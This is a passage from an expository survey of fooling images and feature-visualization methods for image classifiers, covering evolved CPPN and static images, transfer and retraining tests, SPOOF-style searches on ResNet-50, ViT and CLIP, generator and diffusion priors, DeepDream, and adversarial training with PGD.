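The CPPN images usually contain some feature of the target class. The baseball picture has red stitching on a white background, the starfish picture has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the remote control is a grid of buttons. A few, such as the matchstick and the sunglasses, resemble the object once the viewer knows the label. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the search rewards an image for containing a discriminative feature, a pattern that separates the class from the other 999, but not for showing the rest of the object.

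Closely related classes often had similar images. In one run, three kinds of lizard shared one design, and three kinds of toy dog shared another. A different run produced different designs for the same animals, so there are many separate ways to get a high score for one class.

Many of the pictures repeat a motif. CPPNs produce repetition easily, so this could have been a side effect of the encoding. To check, Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies by hand and ran the pictures through the network again. The network's confidence fell slightly for many images, so the extra copies had been raising it. They concluded that such networks tend to learn low- and middle-level features rather than the global structure of objects, because a network that had learned how a fox is put together should be less confident when a picture has many pairs of ears. The images of Simonyan and colleagues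 support this, since they also repeat fox ears and were made without a CPPN. But Nguyen and colleagues only removed parts and didn't rearrange them, so their test can't show whether arrangement has no effect on the network's confidence or just less effect than the number of parts.

Fooling images were harder to produce for dogs and cats than for most other classes. Nguyen and colleagues give two possible reasons. ImageNet has so many photographs of dogs and cats that the network may have overfitted them less. The softmax may instead be responsible, because a pattern that raises the score for "Japanese spaniel" probably raises the score for "Blenheim spaniel" too, and then neither can get close to 100%. More data should make the network harder to fool if the first reason is right, and more classes should do so if the second is. Searching for images that maximize the logit, which the scores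 of other classes do not reduce, would help to separate the two.

Gradient ascent on the same network produced images unlike either the static or the CPPN patterns. When Nguyen and colleagues added strong blurring at every step, many classes never reached 99% confidence, but some of the pictures became clearer.

### Showing the images to a second network

If a fooling image exploited only accidents in one network's weights, it should not fool other networks. The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports a test of this, in which Nguyen and colleagues evolved CPPN images on one network and showed them to another. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights agreed on the top label for 64.4% of the images, compared with about 0.1% expected from guessing. Two digit networks agreed on 46.0%, compared with 10% from guessing.

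High confidence carried over much less often than the label. Both networks gave the same label with at least 99% confidence for only 6.1% of the ImageNet images and 27.3% of the digit images. When the ImageNet networks agreed, the one used in the search was more confident in 96.6% of cases. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, a more accurate network with a different layout, agreed less often, on 20.7% of images evolved on GoogLeNet and 17.3% of images evolved on AlexNet. These images therefore seem to combine patterns that many networks learn from ImageNet with fine detail that works on only one network.

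Nguyen and colleagues also tried to fool three networks at once by evolving images for the highest average confidence across AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet. After 4,000 generations, the average reached 90% or more for 231 of the 1,000 classes. An average of 90% requires at least 70% from each network, so those images fooled all three. The median of 65.2% doesn't show that a typical image did the same, because two networks at nearly 100% and a third at zero also average about 66%, and AlexNet and CaffeNet have almost the same design.

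A different kind of search suggests that transfer between networks gets harder as the task gets more complex. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, started from photographs and changed each one by at least a set amount while keeping the network's label correct. The objects turned into coloured noise, but the network's confidence stayed near 100%. A second network of a different design still gave the original label to about 97% of the altered digits and 36% of the CIFAR-10 images, but only 10% of the pictures from a ten-class subset of ImageNet. With larger changes, the ImageNet figure fell to zero. Some of the agreement on digits may come from remnants of the original digit, which would be absent in a search that starts from noise.

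### Retraining on the images that fooled the network

Adding fooling images to the training set under their own label did not help when Nguyen and colleagues tried it with LeNet. They gave the network an eleventh class containing 6,000 CPPN images and retrained it. They then repeatedly evolved new images against the latest network, added 1,000 of them to the class, and retrained, until they had a series of 15 networks. Median confidence on the newly evolved images fell to 72.5% for the fourth network but rose to 97.6% for the fifth and was 99.15% for the last, when fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set.

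On ImageNet they retrained the network once, adding a 1,001st class of 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many images as an ordinary class has. The median confidence that evolution could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, and accuracy on the original photographs did not change. Retraining with a fooling class of normal size did not prevent fooling.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the results differ because CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. They have some evidence for this. The retrained ImageNet network put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, none of which had been in its training set, in the class for fooling images. The network had learned, at least in part, to spot the style of a CPPN, even in pictures of recognisable objects.

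The retrained network may therefore still have had fooling images, despite the fall to 11.7%. That figure is the median result of one kind of search with a fixed budget, and the network had just been trained to reject the images that kind of search produces. Nguyen and colleagues did not report attacking the retrained network with static or with gradient ascent. They also stopped after one round of retraining, whereas on digits the confidence had dipped and then recovered. Their results on the original AlexNet show why a failed search is weak evidence. The direct encoding reached a median of only 21.59%, which alone would have made that network seem fairly safe, yet gradient ascent reached 99.99%.

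### The photographs that networks treat as typical

The results are very different when the candidates are real photographs. In *What is the doggest dog?*, Filus and Domańska (2025) used 42 networks trained on ImageNet to find the most and least typical members of everyday categories, such as dog, bird and fish. The networks included convolutional networks, which use sliding filters, as well as vision transformers and hybrids of the two. They report that networks of different designs agreed to a significant degree, and that the results largely matched human judgements of typicality.

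Other researchers have used a network's score directly as a measure of typicality. *Global Semantic Description of Objects based on Prototype Theory* (2019) uses typical examples of each class to build its descriptions. Because no dataset marked which images were typical, the paper counts an image as typical if the network's response for its class exceeds 0.99, citing earlier evidence that the last layer's output signals typicality.

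That rule is reasonable for choosing among photographs of dogs. Applying it to every possible picture would make the static-like images that AlexNet labelled with 99% confidence count as typical members of 45 classes. The score seems to rank real members of a class roughly as people do, but it stops doing so when the search can include images that aren't photographs. A sensible choice of "doggest dog" is therefore no evidence of what an unrestricted search would find for "dog".

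### ResNet-50 and a vision transformer

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated both evolutionary searches on AlexNet and on two newer, much more accurate classifiers. ResNet-50 is a much deeper convolutional network than AlexNet. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and lets every square influence how the network processes the others. They ran each search twice, first with roughly the original budget (2,000 tries per class for CPPNs and 8,000 for the direct encoding) and then with 50,000 tries per class.

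They also introduced a simpler method, SPOOF, which starts from a black picture. At each step it changes one randomly chosen colour value of one pixel to a random new value, and keeps the change only if the classifier's confidence in the target class rises. It does this 50,000 times, without gradients or a population of pictures. The table gives the median confidence in the target class over all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

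| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct encoding, original budget | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Direct encoding, 50,000 tries | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| CPPN, original budget | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| CPPN, 50,000 tries | 99.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| SPOOF, 50,000 tries | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

The AlexNet results at the original budget are close to those of Nguyen and colleagues. With about six times as many tries, the direct encoding's median confidence on AlexNet rose from 25.9% to 99.9%. The 2014 search was therefore too short to find the static images that AlexNet classifies with high confidence, which exist for most classes.

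Greater accuracy did not make the networks resistant to fooling. ResNet-50 was the hardest of the three to fool with CPPNs, but SPOOF still got it to 98.0%. The vision transformer was the easiest to fool with static. The direct encoding succeeded on all 1,000 of its classes even at the original budget, and SPOOF needed only 13,700 tries per class to reach a median of 95% on it. Gupta and colleagues conclude that ViT-B/16 is the most vulnerable of the three, which holds for static and sparse dots but not for CPPN patterns, where AlexNet's median was higher. They also tested only one trained copy of each design, and the networks' training may have differed in other ways, so we can't tell from these results whether transformers as such are easier to fool.

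SPOOF changed between 1% and 4% of the picture, leaving a black canvas with scattered coloured dots and no stitching or buttons. This complicates Nguyen and colleagues' explanation of their CPPN images, because a visible piece of the object is one way to get a high score but evidently isn't necessary. The medians don't show some of SPOOF's failures. Its average confidence on AlexNet was only 75.4%, so it failed on a minority of classes, while on ViT-B/16 the average was 99.4%.

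Gupta and colleagues also tried retraining the networks with an extra class of 10,000 fooling images. The direct encoding's median fell from 79.5% to 2.6% on ResNet-50 but hardly changed on the other two networks. SPOOF, now with 150,000 tries per class, reached medians of 97.2% on AlexNet, 99.7% on ResNet-50 and almost 100% on ViT-B/16. These figures are not directly comparable with the fall to 11.7% ten years earlier, because Gupta and colleagues adjusted only the last layer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole network for about ten days. A new last layer can only recombine features the network already has. It is an open question whether retraining all of a vision transformer would protect it any better.

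Seeing larger patterns on these designs requires images made with a mild prior. Zhu and Cangelosi note that a search over raw pixels typically ends in high-frequency noise, so they searched over combinations of waves and shifted, scaled or rotated the picture at every step. The images from MobileNet, a small convolutional network, showed clusters of repeated ladybirds or butterflies, much like the repetition on AlexNet. Those from ViT-B/16 were more abstract and diffuse, without clear boundaries. Zhu and Cangelosi did not report the networks' confidence in any of these images.

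### CLIP and other encoders

CLIP scores how well a picture matches a caption, rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels. It turns each into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. The score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. According to *FoCLIP* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), even a well-matched picture and caption usually score no more than about 0.3.

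*SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) applied the dot-by-dot search to OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP, starting from a blank white image. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the target was the caption "a photo of a" followed by the class name. The blank image had an average similarity of 0.176 to the target caption, and real photographs of the class averaged 0.267. After 50,000 tries, the nearly blank images averaged 0.331. The search had changed 0.29% of the colour values, or about 440 out of 150,528. For 94.1% of the targets, the intended caption scored higher than all 999 others.

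The results for DINOv3 are evidence against blaming this on the mismatch between CLIP's image and text embeddings, which never line up exactly. DINOv3 learns from images alone, so Gupta and colleagues used the average embedding of 50 real photographs as the target for each class. With their dotted images, the right class ranked first for 85.8% of targets. The dotted images had a higher median similarity than real photographs (0.637 to 0.610) but a lower mean (0.537 to 0.580).

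Gupta and colleagues gradually blended each dotted image into a real photograph of its class and measured the similarity along the way. The similarity often dropped sharply in the middle and recovered only near the photograph, so the two are separate peaks in similarity, and the dotted image is not a faint version of the photograph. Images made for OpenCLIP also transferred only weakly to DINOv3, and vice versa.

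Gradient-based searches on CLIP also produce unrecognisable images. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes a search that starts from a grey picture with faint noise and takes 500 steps towards a caption. With ordinary encoders, the resulting images are uninterpretable to people. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) describes a search for a beautiful, detailed photo of the University of Cambridge. Plain gradient steps at full resolution gave pure noise, and adding random noise to the pixels during the search produced only a hint of structure.

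These scores can far exceed those of any ordinary photograph. Chen and colleagues started from a picture of sunflowers and searched for one image to match ten captions naming famous artworks and artists. The search penalised uneven scores and pixels outside the valid range, and the resulting image averaged about 0.66 across the captions, roughly twice what a well-matched photograph scores on a single caption. A plain gradient search, like the one used to make CLIPMasterPrints (images made to match many captions at once), left noise-like artefacts.

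There seems to be no published figure for the confidence that an unrestricted search can reach on an ImageNet classifier newer than ViT-B/16, which dates from 2020. Nobody appears to have repeated Nguyen and colleagues' transfer test, or their full retraining, on a vision transformer. The results for OpenCLIP and DINOv3 are similarities and ranks among 1,000 targets, so they cannot be compared with a softmax confidence of 99.99%. Models that take a picture and answer in free text have no fixed set of class scores to maximise, so a comparable experiment would need a different objective.

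## Searching among natural-looking images

A search restricted to natural-looking images often returns a recognisable bell pepper or volcano, but it is hard to tell how much of the picture comes from the classifier. The classifier only scores images, while the image prior that keeps them natural-looking can be anything from a mild preference for smoothness to a second network trained to generate images. If the prior can produce peppers by itself, a realistic pepper is weak evidence that the classifier has learned what peppers look like.

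*Feature Visualization* places the methods on a scale from unconstrained searches, which produce fooling images, to picking photographs from a dataset. Methods closer to the photograph end give more realistic pictures, but those pictures are more likely to show things the network doesn't respond to.

### Priors that contain no objects

The patterns that spoil an unconstrained search are mostly very fine. They come partly from the network's layout. Pooling layers, and filters that move several pixels at a time, give some pixels more influence than their neighbours. This creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, and every step of the search adds a little of it to the image.

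A roughness penalty counteracts this directly. A common choice is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image slightly at every step works much like a penalty that is larger for finer detail. Both methods also soften real edges. A bilateral filter, which averages only neighbours of similar colour, preserves them better.

With blurring, the update becomes x ← r(x) + ε ∂S_c/∂x, where r is the blur. Nguyen and colleagues point out in their 2019 survey that this form is more flexible than subtracting a penalty, because r can be any operation, including one without a usable gradient. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several such operations and produced clearer images than earlier work.

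Another method shifts, rotates or rescales the picture at random before each step, and even small movements help a great deal. Most steps then don't reinforce a pattern that raises the score only when it lines up with the pooling grid, whereas a curve or a patch of fur still raises the score after moving a few pixels.

None of these rules contains any information about particular objects, so any object that appears in the image must come from the classifier. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, got a recognisable banana from random noise by requiring the picture to have statistics like those of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. When they searched for dumbbells, the pictures showed dumbbells with a weightlifter's arm attached. A preference for smoothness can't produce an arm, and presumably few of the network's training images showed a dumbbell without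 one.

The arrangement of the parts is harder to explain. With hand-made rules, the picture for "bell pepper" tends to show several pieces of shiny skin instead of one pepper. The network may have learned only the skin. But the search method may also be a cause, because changing individual pixels makes it easy to add another piece of skin and hard to coordinate distant regions to form one object. The 2019 survey leaves both possibilities open. Researchers have tried to get whole objects by concentrating changes near the centre, enlarging the picture in stages, or starting from an average of training photographs of the class. The last method makes the result harder to interpret, because the average may already contain a rough outline of the object.

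### Different coordinates, same peaks

*Feature Visualization* represents an image as a sum of waves, and the search adjusts the strength of each wave instead of the value of each pixel. This Fourier parametrisation changes the resulting image without adding a penalty term to the objective.

Natural photographs contain much more gradual variation than fine detail. If f is the number of cycles across the picture, the energy at that frequency falls roughly as 1/f². Let a_f be the strength of a wave, and let the search adjust z_f = f·a_f, which puts all frequencies on a common scale. The slope with respect to z_f is 1/f times the slope with respect to a_f, and a change in z_f moves a_f by only 1/f as much. Each step therefore changes the strength of the wave by

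Δa_f = (ε/f²) ∂S_c/∂a_f.

For the same slope, a wave with 100 cycles across the picture changes 10,000 times more slowly than a wave with one cycle. The method treats colour similarly. Red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together in photographs, so the method measures their correlations in the training set and searches in coordinates that remove those correlations.

This prior does not rule out any picture or move any peak of the score. It only influences which peak the search reaches. The noisy pictures and the recognisable ones are therefore both peaks of the same function, and the prior adds no objects of its own.

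MACO, a method from 2023, turns the preference for natural-looking images into a rule by constraining the strength of the waves at each frequency in the image. The search then mainly changes the positions of the waves, which determine where edges and shapes fall.

### DeepDream

DeepDream, which grew out of the experiments in *Inceptionism*, usually starts from a photograph and has no target class. It changes the picture to increase whatever a chosen layer already detects. In *Feature Visualization*, the objective is the sum of the squared activations, Σ a_i². Its gradient is Σ 2a_i ∂a_i/∂x, so each unit influences the pixels in proportion to how active it already is. If part of a cloud slightly resembles a bird, the first step strengthens the resemblance, which makes the bird-detecting units more active, so the next step strengthens it further.

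Early layers produce strokes and simple ornaments, and later layers produce whole animals or buildings. Mordvintsev and colleagues saw mostly animals when they used a network trained mostly on pictures of animals. The starting photograph also influences the result. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, and leaves with birds and insects. To produce scenes that came only from the network and the search procedure, they started from noise, used a network trained on photographs of places, and repeatedly zoomed in on the output.

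According to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018), Google released the code soon after the first images appeared, and a small art movement grew out of it. The images are informal evidence about the classifier, since nobody ran the two networks on the same pictures under matched settings. Like the dumbbells, though, they suggest that the training data determine which objects appear.

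### Searching inside a trained generator

A network trained to generate images provides a much stronger prior. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) used a generator that turns a list of 4,096 numbers, called a code, into an image. During training, CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet, converted each photograph into a code at the sixth of its eight layers, and the generator learned to reconstruct the photograph from that code. The training loss measured how far the reconstruction was from the original, both in its pixels and in CaffeNet's internal features. The generator was also trained to fool a discriminator, a separate network that learned to tell generated images from photographs.

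The search leaves all these weights frozen and moves only the code h:

h* = arg max over h of [ S_c(G(h)) − λ‖h‖ ],

where G is the generator and λ is 0.005. Backpropagation runs from the class score down through the classifier to the picture, and then through the generator to the code. After each step, the search clips every number in the code to a range based on the codes of real photographs. This clipping made the pictures substantially better.

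The pictures looked almost real, with a single table lamp or candle in natural colours. Generators that worked from CaffeNet's earlier layers gave repeated fragments, because each number in such a code affects only a small part of the picture, whereas codes from the later layers describe the whole picture at once. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the classifier's last layer captures a lot of global structure, contrary to what the fooling images of 2014 had suggested. They also found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated a unit and how recognisable the picture was.

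### Testing what the generator contributes

The generator itself could have supplied that structure. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks of CaffeNet's design, each on 2,000 classes, half of them the ordinary ImageNet classes and half containing altered versions of the same photographs. They cut the photographs into quarters and reassembled them in random order for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the photographs for the third. They then ran the search with the same generator on all three networks. It returned cut-up objects, wrongly coloured objects and objects with washed-out detail for the altered classes, but often returned coherent, sharp and naturally coloured objects for the ordinary ones.

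The generator therefore draws unnatural pictures when they raise the classifier's score. This is good evidence that the classifier influences layout, colour and sharpness, but weaker evidence about where the layout comes from with an ordinary classifier. The test network was trained to tell whole birds from cut-up ones, so it had to take arrangement into account. An ordinary ImageNet classifier has no scrambled classes to rule out. If it ignored arrangement, the generator's tendency to draw whole objects would determine the layout, and the picture would look just as coherent.

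Other experiments kept the generator fixed and varied the classifier's training. Networks trained on only 10% or 25% of ImageNet gave recognisable pictures, but worse ones than a network trained on the whole dataset. The three networks labelled 20.2%, 31.5% and 57.4% of held-out photographs correctly. In a video of one network's training, the pictures for "swimming trunks" first showed people against a blue ocean and only later the clothing.

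Nguyen and colleagues also asked why the pictures for some classes showed whole objects while others showed blobs of fur or a bus half out of view. A standard view appeared in 31% of the training photographs of table lamps but only 2% of those of school buses. For five classes like school buses, they moved the standard views into separate new classes and trained a network on the result. The pictures for the new classes showed entire buses and dogs standing on their feet. The generator was the same, so the difference came from what the classifier had learned.

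A failed search reported in the 2019 survey supports the same conclusion. The search was for pictures that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", but it returned branches and trees with no birds. When Nguyen and colleagues erased the bird from a real photograph, the network's caption still mentioned one. The prior had not filled in the missing object, and the odd pictures reflected a real flaw in the network.

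But the generator also limits what a search can show. With the CaffeNet generator, pictures were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for a 50-layer ResNet, although both networks are more accurate than CaffeNet. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the generator suits networks similar to the one it learned to reverse, or that gradients travel less well through deeper networks. Either way, a poor picture doesn't show that the classifier has learned less. The best pictures came when CaffeNet was both the classifier and the source of the codes, so the generator was partly built from the network under study.

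The generator can still draw some things outside its training categories. Combined with a network that classifies scenes, it produced ballrooms, jail cells and picnic areas. ImageNet has few scene categories, though its photographs of objects presumably include rooms and landscapes in the background.

### Adding a model of which codes are likely

Generator searches often returned nearly the same picture from different starting points. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, addressed this by replacing the search for one best picture with a random walk through good ones. In terms of the picture x, each step is

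x ← x + ε₁ ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(c|x)/∂x + noise.

The first term moves the picture towards a generic realistic image, the second moves it towards the chosen class, and the noise keeps it from settling in one place. If the two weights are equal and suit the amount of noise, the walk approximately samples from p(x|c), the distribution of natural pictures of the class. Nguyen and colleagues got better results by setting the two weights separately.

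Nobody can compute p(x) exactly for photographs, but the step needs only its slope. A denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove added noise, provides an estimate. If R(x) is its cleaned-up version of x and the noise it learned to remove has variance σ², then

∂log p(x)/∂x ≈ (R(x) − x)/σ².

The network's correction to a picture thus points towards more likely pictures. This worked poorly on pixels, because the model fitted the data badly and the walk moved slowly. The best version worked on codes and reused the existing networks as the denoiser. It draws a picture from the current code, converts the picture back into a code with CaffeNet, and moves the current code slightly towards the result. Codes that don't correspond to a realistic picture tend to come back as codes for more realistic pictures.

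The pictures became much more varied within a class. A small weight on the prior let the walk move quickly between different pictures, while a large weight pulled the pictures towards generic images that no longer clearly belonged to the class.

The search could still produce fooling images despite the prior. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with a captioning network, some searches returned unrecognisable pictures that the captioner scored highly for the target caption. Other searches failed on "people" and "giraffe", which were not categories in the generator's training set. The captioner might have learned what a giraffe looks like, but this search can't reveal that if the generator can't produce one.

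### Direct Ascent Synthesis

The clearest way to separate the two contributions is to produce recognisable scenes without any trained prior. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) did this with CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. The method does not require training a generator, and a search takes seconds on one graphics processor.

The method writes the picture as a sum of components of different resolutions, from 1×1 to 224×224:

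I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ_r resize₂₂₄(P_r) ).

Each P_r is a small colour picture, r pixels on a side, which the formula enlarges to 224×224 before adding it to the others. The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, and the formula rescales the result so that every pixel is between 0 and 1. The search adjusts all the P_r at once.

This formula can produce almost any picture, because the 224×224 component alone can do so. Like the Fourier parametrisation, it changes the direction of the search. The 1×1 component sets one colour for the whole picture, so its slope is the sum of the slopes at all 50,176 pixels, apart from the effect of tanh. If most of those slopes favour more brightness, the sum is very large and the whole picture brightens quickly. If the slopes alternate in sign from pixel to pixel, as they do for fine noise, they cancel. The same happens on a smaller scale in each intermediate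 component, so broad shapes form before fine texture.

One search runs as follows.

1. Convert the caption into its CLIP embedding.
2. Build the picture from its components on a canvas of 336×336 pixels, which leaves a margin for shifting.
3. Make 32 copies, each shifted by up to 56 pixels in either direction and with random noise of standard deviation 0.2 added to the pixels.
4. Score each copy against the caption with three CLIP models, one from OpenAI and two OpenCLIP models trained on different datasets.
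5. Average the gradients and move every component in the direction that raises the score.
6. Repeat for 100 steps, then crop the central 224×224 pixels.

Fort and Whitaker scored images against other phrases as well as the caption. With the caption alone, CLIP tends to give high scores to pictures that spell it out in letters, so they subtracted 0.3 times the score for "Optical Character Recognition". They subtracted the same multiple of the score for "multiple exposure" to prevent overlapping images, and added a weighted phrase about computer rendering to improve the look. Some of the coherence therefore comes from these extra phrases, although CLIP still determines how well an image matches them.

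The paper compares three versions of the search to find out what each part does. Changing the pixels directly produced images that looked like noise. Adding the shifts, the added noise and the three-model ensemble produced some structure but no coherent scene. Adding the components of different resolutions as well produced a recognisable scene. The paper reports that neither the random changes nor the components are sufficient alone. The ensemble improves the pictures only marginally, and one model is enough.

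With the full method, four independent searches for a volcanic eruption in Iceland gave four different scenes with plumes of smoke and plausible landscapes. Searches for national flags gave imperfect but recognisable ones, including the Swiss cross and Brazil's stars. Another test used an existing picture's embedding as the target, 512 numbers that compress the picture's 150,528 pixel values. The search recovered the main elements and style of the original, with different details each time.

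None of the components contains a volcano or a flag, so this content has to come from CLIP. This is stronger evidence than the generator experiments provide, because the prior here has learned nothing about objects. However, CLIP does not necessarily score volcanoes higher than noise. Nearly blank pictures with scattered dots can outscore real photographs on OpenCLIP, and Fort and Whitaker describe the natural scenes and the noise as alternative pictures with the same embedding.

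The evidence is mostly visual. In the one measurement the paper reports, the energy of a generated picture falls with frequency roughly as it does in photographs. This gives the method some support, but a search that favours broad shapes would tend to produce such a spectrum whatever CLIP had learned. The paper gives no ratings by independent viewers and no success rate over a large set of captions, and it notes that quality varies between runs and captions. Some CLIP models worked particularly badly for no obvious reason. The paper also offers no complete theory of why the method avoids noise so well, so a failed search could reflect either what the model has learned or an unexplained feature of the search.

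A different approach removes the need for such a prior by changing the classifier instead, training it to resist small perturbations.

### Trading the class score for naturalness

Every method with a learned prior has to decide how much naturalness to give up for a higher score. Classifier-guided diffusion has an explicit setting for this. At each denoising step, a diffusion model follows its estimate of the slope of log p(x), and classifier guidance adds w times the slope of log p(c|x), much as in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*. Ideally, the pictures then follow a distribution proportional to

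p(x) · p(c|x)^w.

With w = 0 the classifier has no influence, and with w = 1 the result is the natural distribution of pictures in the class. Larger values favour pictures that the classifier assigns to the class with higher confidence. As w grows without limit, the prior only excludes pictures to which it gives zero probability, and the method becomes a search for the highest confidence again.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive a similar rule from a principle. They look for a distribution of pictures q whose average score is at least some target, and which otherwise differs as little as possible from the natural distribution p. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log[q(x)/p(x)] over pictures drawn from q. The best choice is

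q(x) = p(x) exp(β s(x)) / Z,

where s is the score, β depends on the target, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. With s(x) = log p(c|x), this is classifier guidance with w = β.

The toy problem with 10,000 pixels shows how far pictures must depart from natural ones to score higher. Let p be the pictures of class A and s the log-odds. The formula then adds 0.1β times the hidden pattern to the average picture and leaves the noise unchanged. The average log-odds rise to 50 + 100β, and the divergence from p is 50β². With β = 1, the log-odds average 150, ten standard deviations above normal, at a divergence of only 50. The pixels match the pattern 56% of the time instead of 52%, so the pictures still look like ordinary static. Reaching 3,000, the score of the full-contrast pattern, requires β = 29.5 and a divergence of about 43,500. The gain in score is proportional to β but the divergence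 is proportional to β², so each equal gain in score adds more divergence than the one before.

A hand-made penalty fits the same formula, as a crude approximation of p(x). Using a smoothness penalty means assuming that smooth pictures are the most common. Zhou and colleagues object to such assumptions, and also to searching for the single most likely picture, which can be very different from a typical one. They say that MACO and VITAL, a method from 2025, have both problems.

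Their alternative draws samples with a diffusion model. At each step, the model estimates the finished picture from the current noisy one. The method then computes how to change the noisy picture so that the estimate scores higher, and adds this change to the ordinary denoising step. They tested it on internal features of a DINOv3 network, not on class labels. They compared it with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which looks for a text prompt that leads a diffusion model to draw high-scoring pictures. Four people and two AI models rated how clearly each set of four pictures conveyed a shared idea, without knowing which method had made it. The table gives averages over 100 randomly chosen features.

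| Method | Average activation | Human rating (1–4) | GPT-5.4 rating | Gemini rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| KL-minimal method | 16.20 | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

At similar activations, the KL-minimal pictures were clearly easier to interpret, but this was a pilot study with only four human raters. Clearer pictures also don't necessarily show more accurately what a feature responds to, because the diffusion model can make almost anything look coherent.

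In another experiment, they guided the diffusion model with both a DINOv3 feature and a fixed text prompt, and varied how closely the picture had to match the prompt. Across four pictures, the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, while the match with the prompt rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content differed greatly. A high activation alone evidently did not determine what the picture showed, and the prompt determined much of the rest.

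Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior can hide unnatural-looking things that the network responds to. A diffusion model trained on photographs is unlikely to generate a dotted black image like the ones that fooled ResNet-50.

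## Classifiers trained to resist small perturbations

Plain gradient ascent can produce recognisable animals without any image prior if the classifier has been made robust by adversarial training. Adversarial training alters each training image, within a small limit, to make the network's error as large as possible, then trains the network to label the altered image correctly.

### An attack inside every training step

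Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss L over the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced this with a problem in two layers:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where x is an image, y is its label, E is the average over the training distribution and S is the set of allowed changes. There are two common ways to limit a change. One is to cap how much any single pixel value can move (the ℓ∞ norm), and the other is to cap the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared movements (the ℓ2 norm). The inner maximum is an attack on one image, and the outer minimum is the training.

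Both problems are too hard to solve exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated them. On CIFAR-10, they let each pixel value change by at most 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Each training step went as follows.

1. Take a photograph and add a random change within the limit.
2. Compute the slope of the loss for every pixel value, and move each value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
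3. Bring back any value that is now more than 8 away from the original.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 seven times in all.
5. Update the weights to lower the loss on the resulting picture, using the original label.

The first four steps are an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). The fifth holds the perturbation fixed, even though changing the weights changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this when the function is smooth and the inner maximum is found exactly. Neither condition holds for a ReLU network attacked for seven steps, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

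Training against a weak attack would give little protection, so it matters how close PGD comes to the worst case. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many peaks that were far apart but had nearly equal losses. An isolated higher peak could still exist, although a gradient search would be unlikely to find it. Training against a one-step attack was much less effective. When the limit on perturbation size was large, the networks learned to handle that attack but had no resistance to PGD.

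Robust classification also needs a larger network. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although they had learned to classify images with ordinary training. A larger CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered photographs with ordinary training. With adversarial training, its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered photographs and 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

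### Why the images become recognisable

A variant of the earlier toy problem shows what adversarial training changes. In this version, 100 of the 10,000 pixels form a cross, and they average +0.2 in class A and −0.2 in class B. The other 9,900 keep their faint hidden pattern, with averages of ±0.05, and every pixel still has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best ordinary classifier weights each pixel in proportion to its average. It misclassifies about one in 24 million pictures. Most of its evidence comes from the faint pattern, which supplies 49.5 of the 57.5 points of log-odds in an average class A picture.

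Now let an attacker move each pixel by up to 0.1. Against the ordinary classifier, all these small movements add up to 103 points, enough to reverse almost every label. For any weighted sum, the worst attack takes 0.1 off the useful average of each pixel that has a weight. The best weights under attack are proportional to what remains:

w_i ∝ sign(μ_i) · max(|μ_i| − ε, 0),

where μ_i is the pixel's average in class A and ε is the attacker's limit. Pixels in the cross have 0.1 left. The faint pixels have nothing left, so their weight is zero. The new classifier labels 97.7% of ordinary pictures and 84% of attacked pictures correctly. It is less accurate on ordinary pictures because it no longer uses the static, which was real evidence.

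The two classifiers also have very different maximal-stimulus images. The ordinary classifier's highest-scoring image is full-contrast static over 99% of its area. The robust classifier's score doesn't depend on the pixels outside the cross, so gradient ascent draws a cross and leaves the rest of the starting image unchanged.

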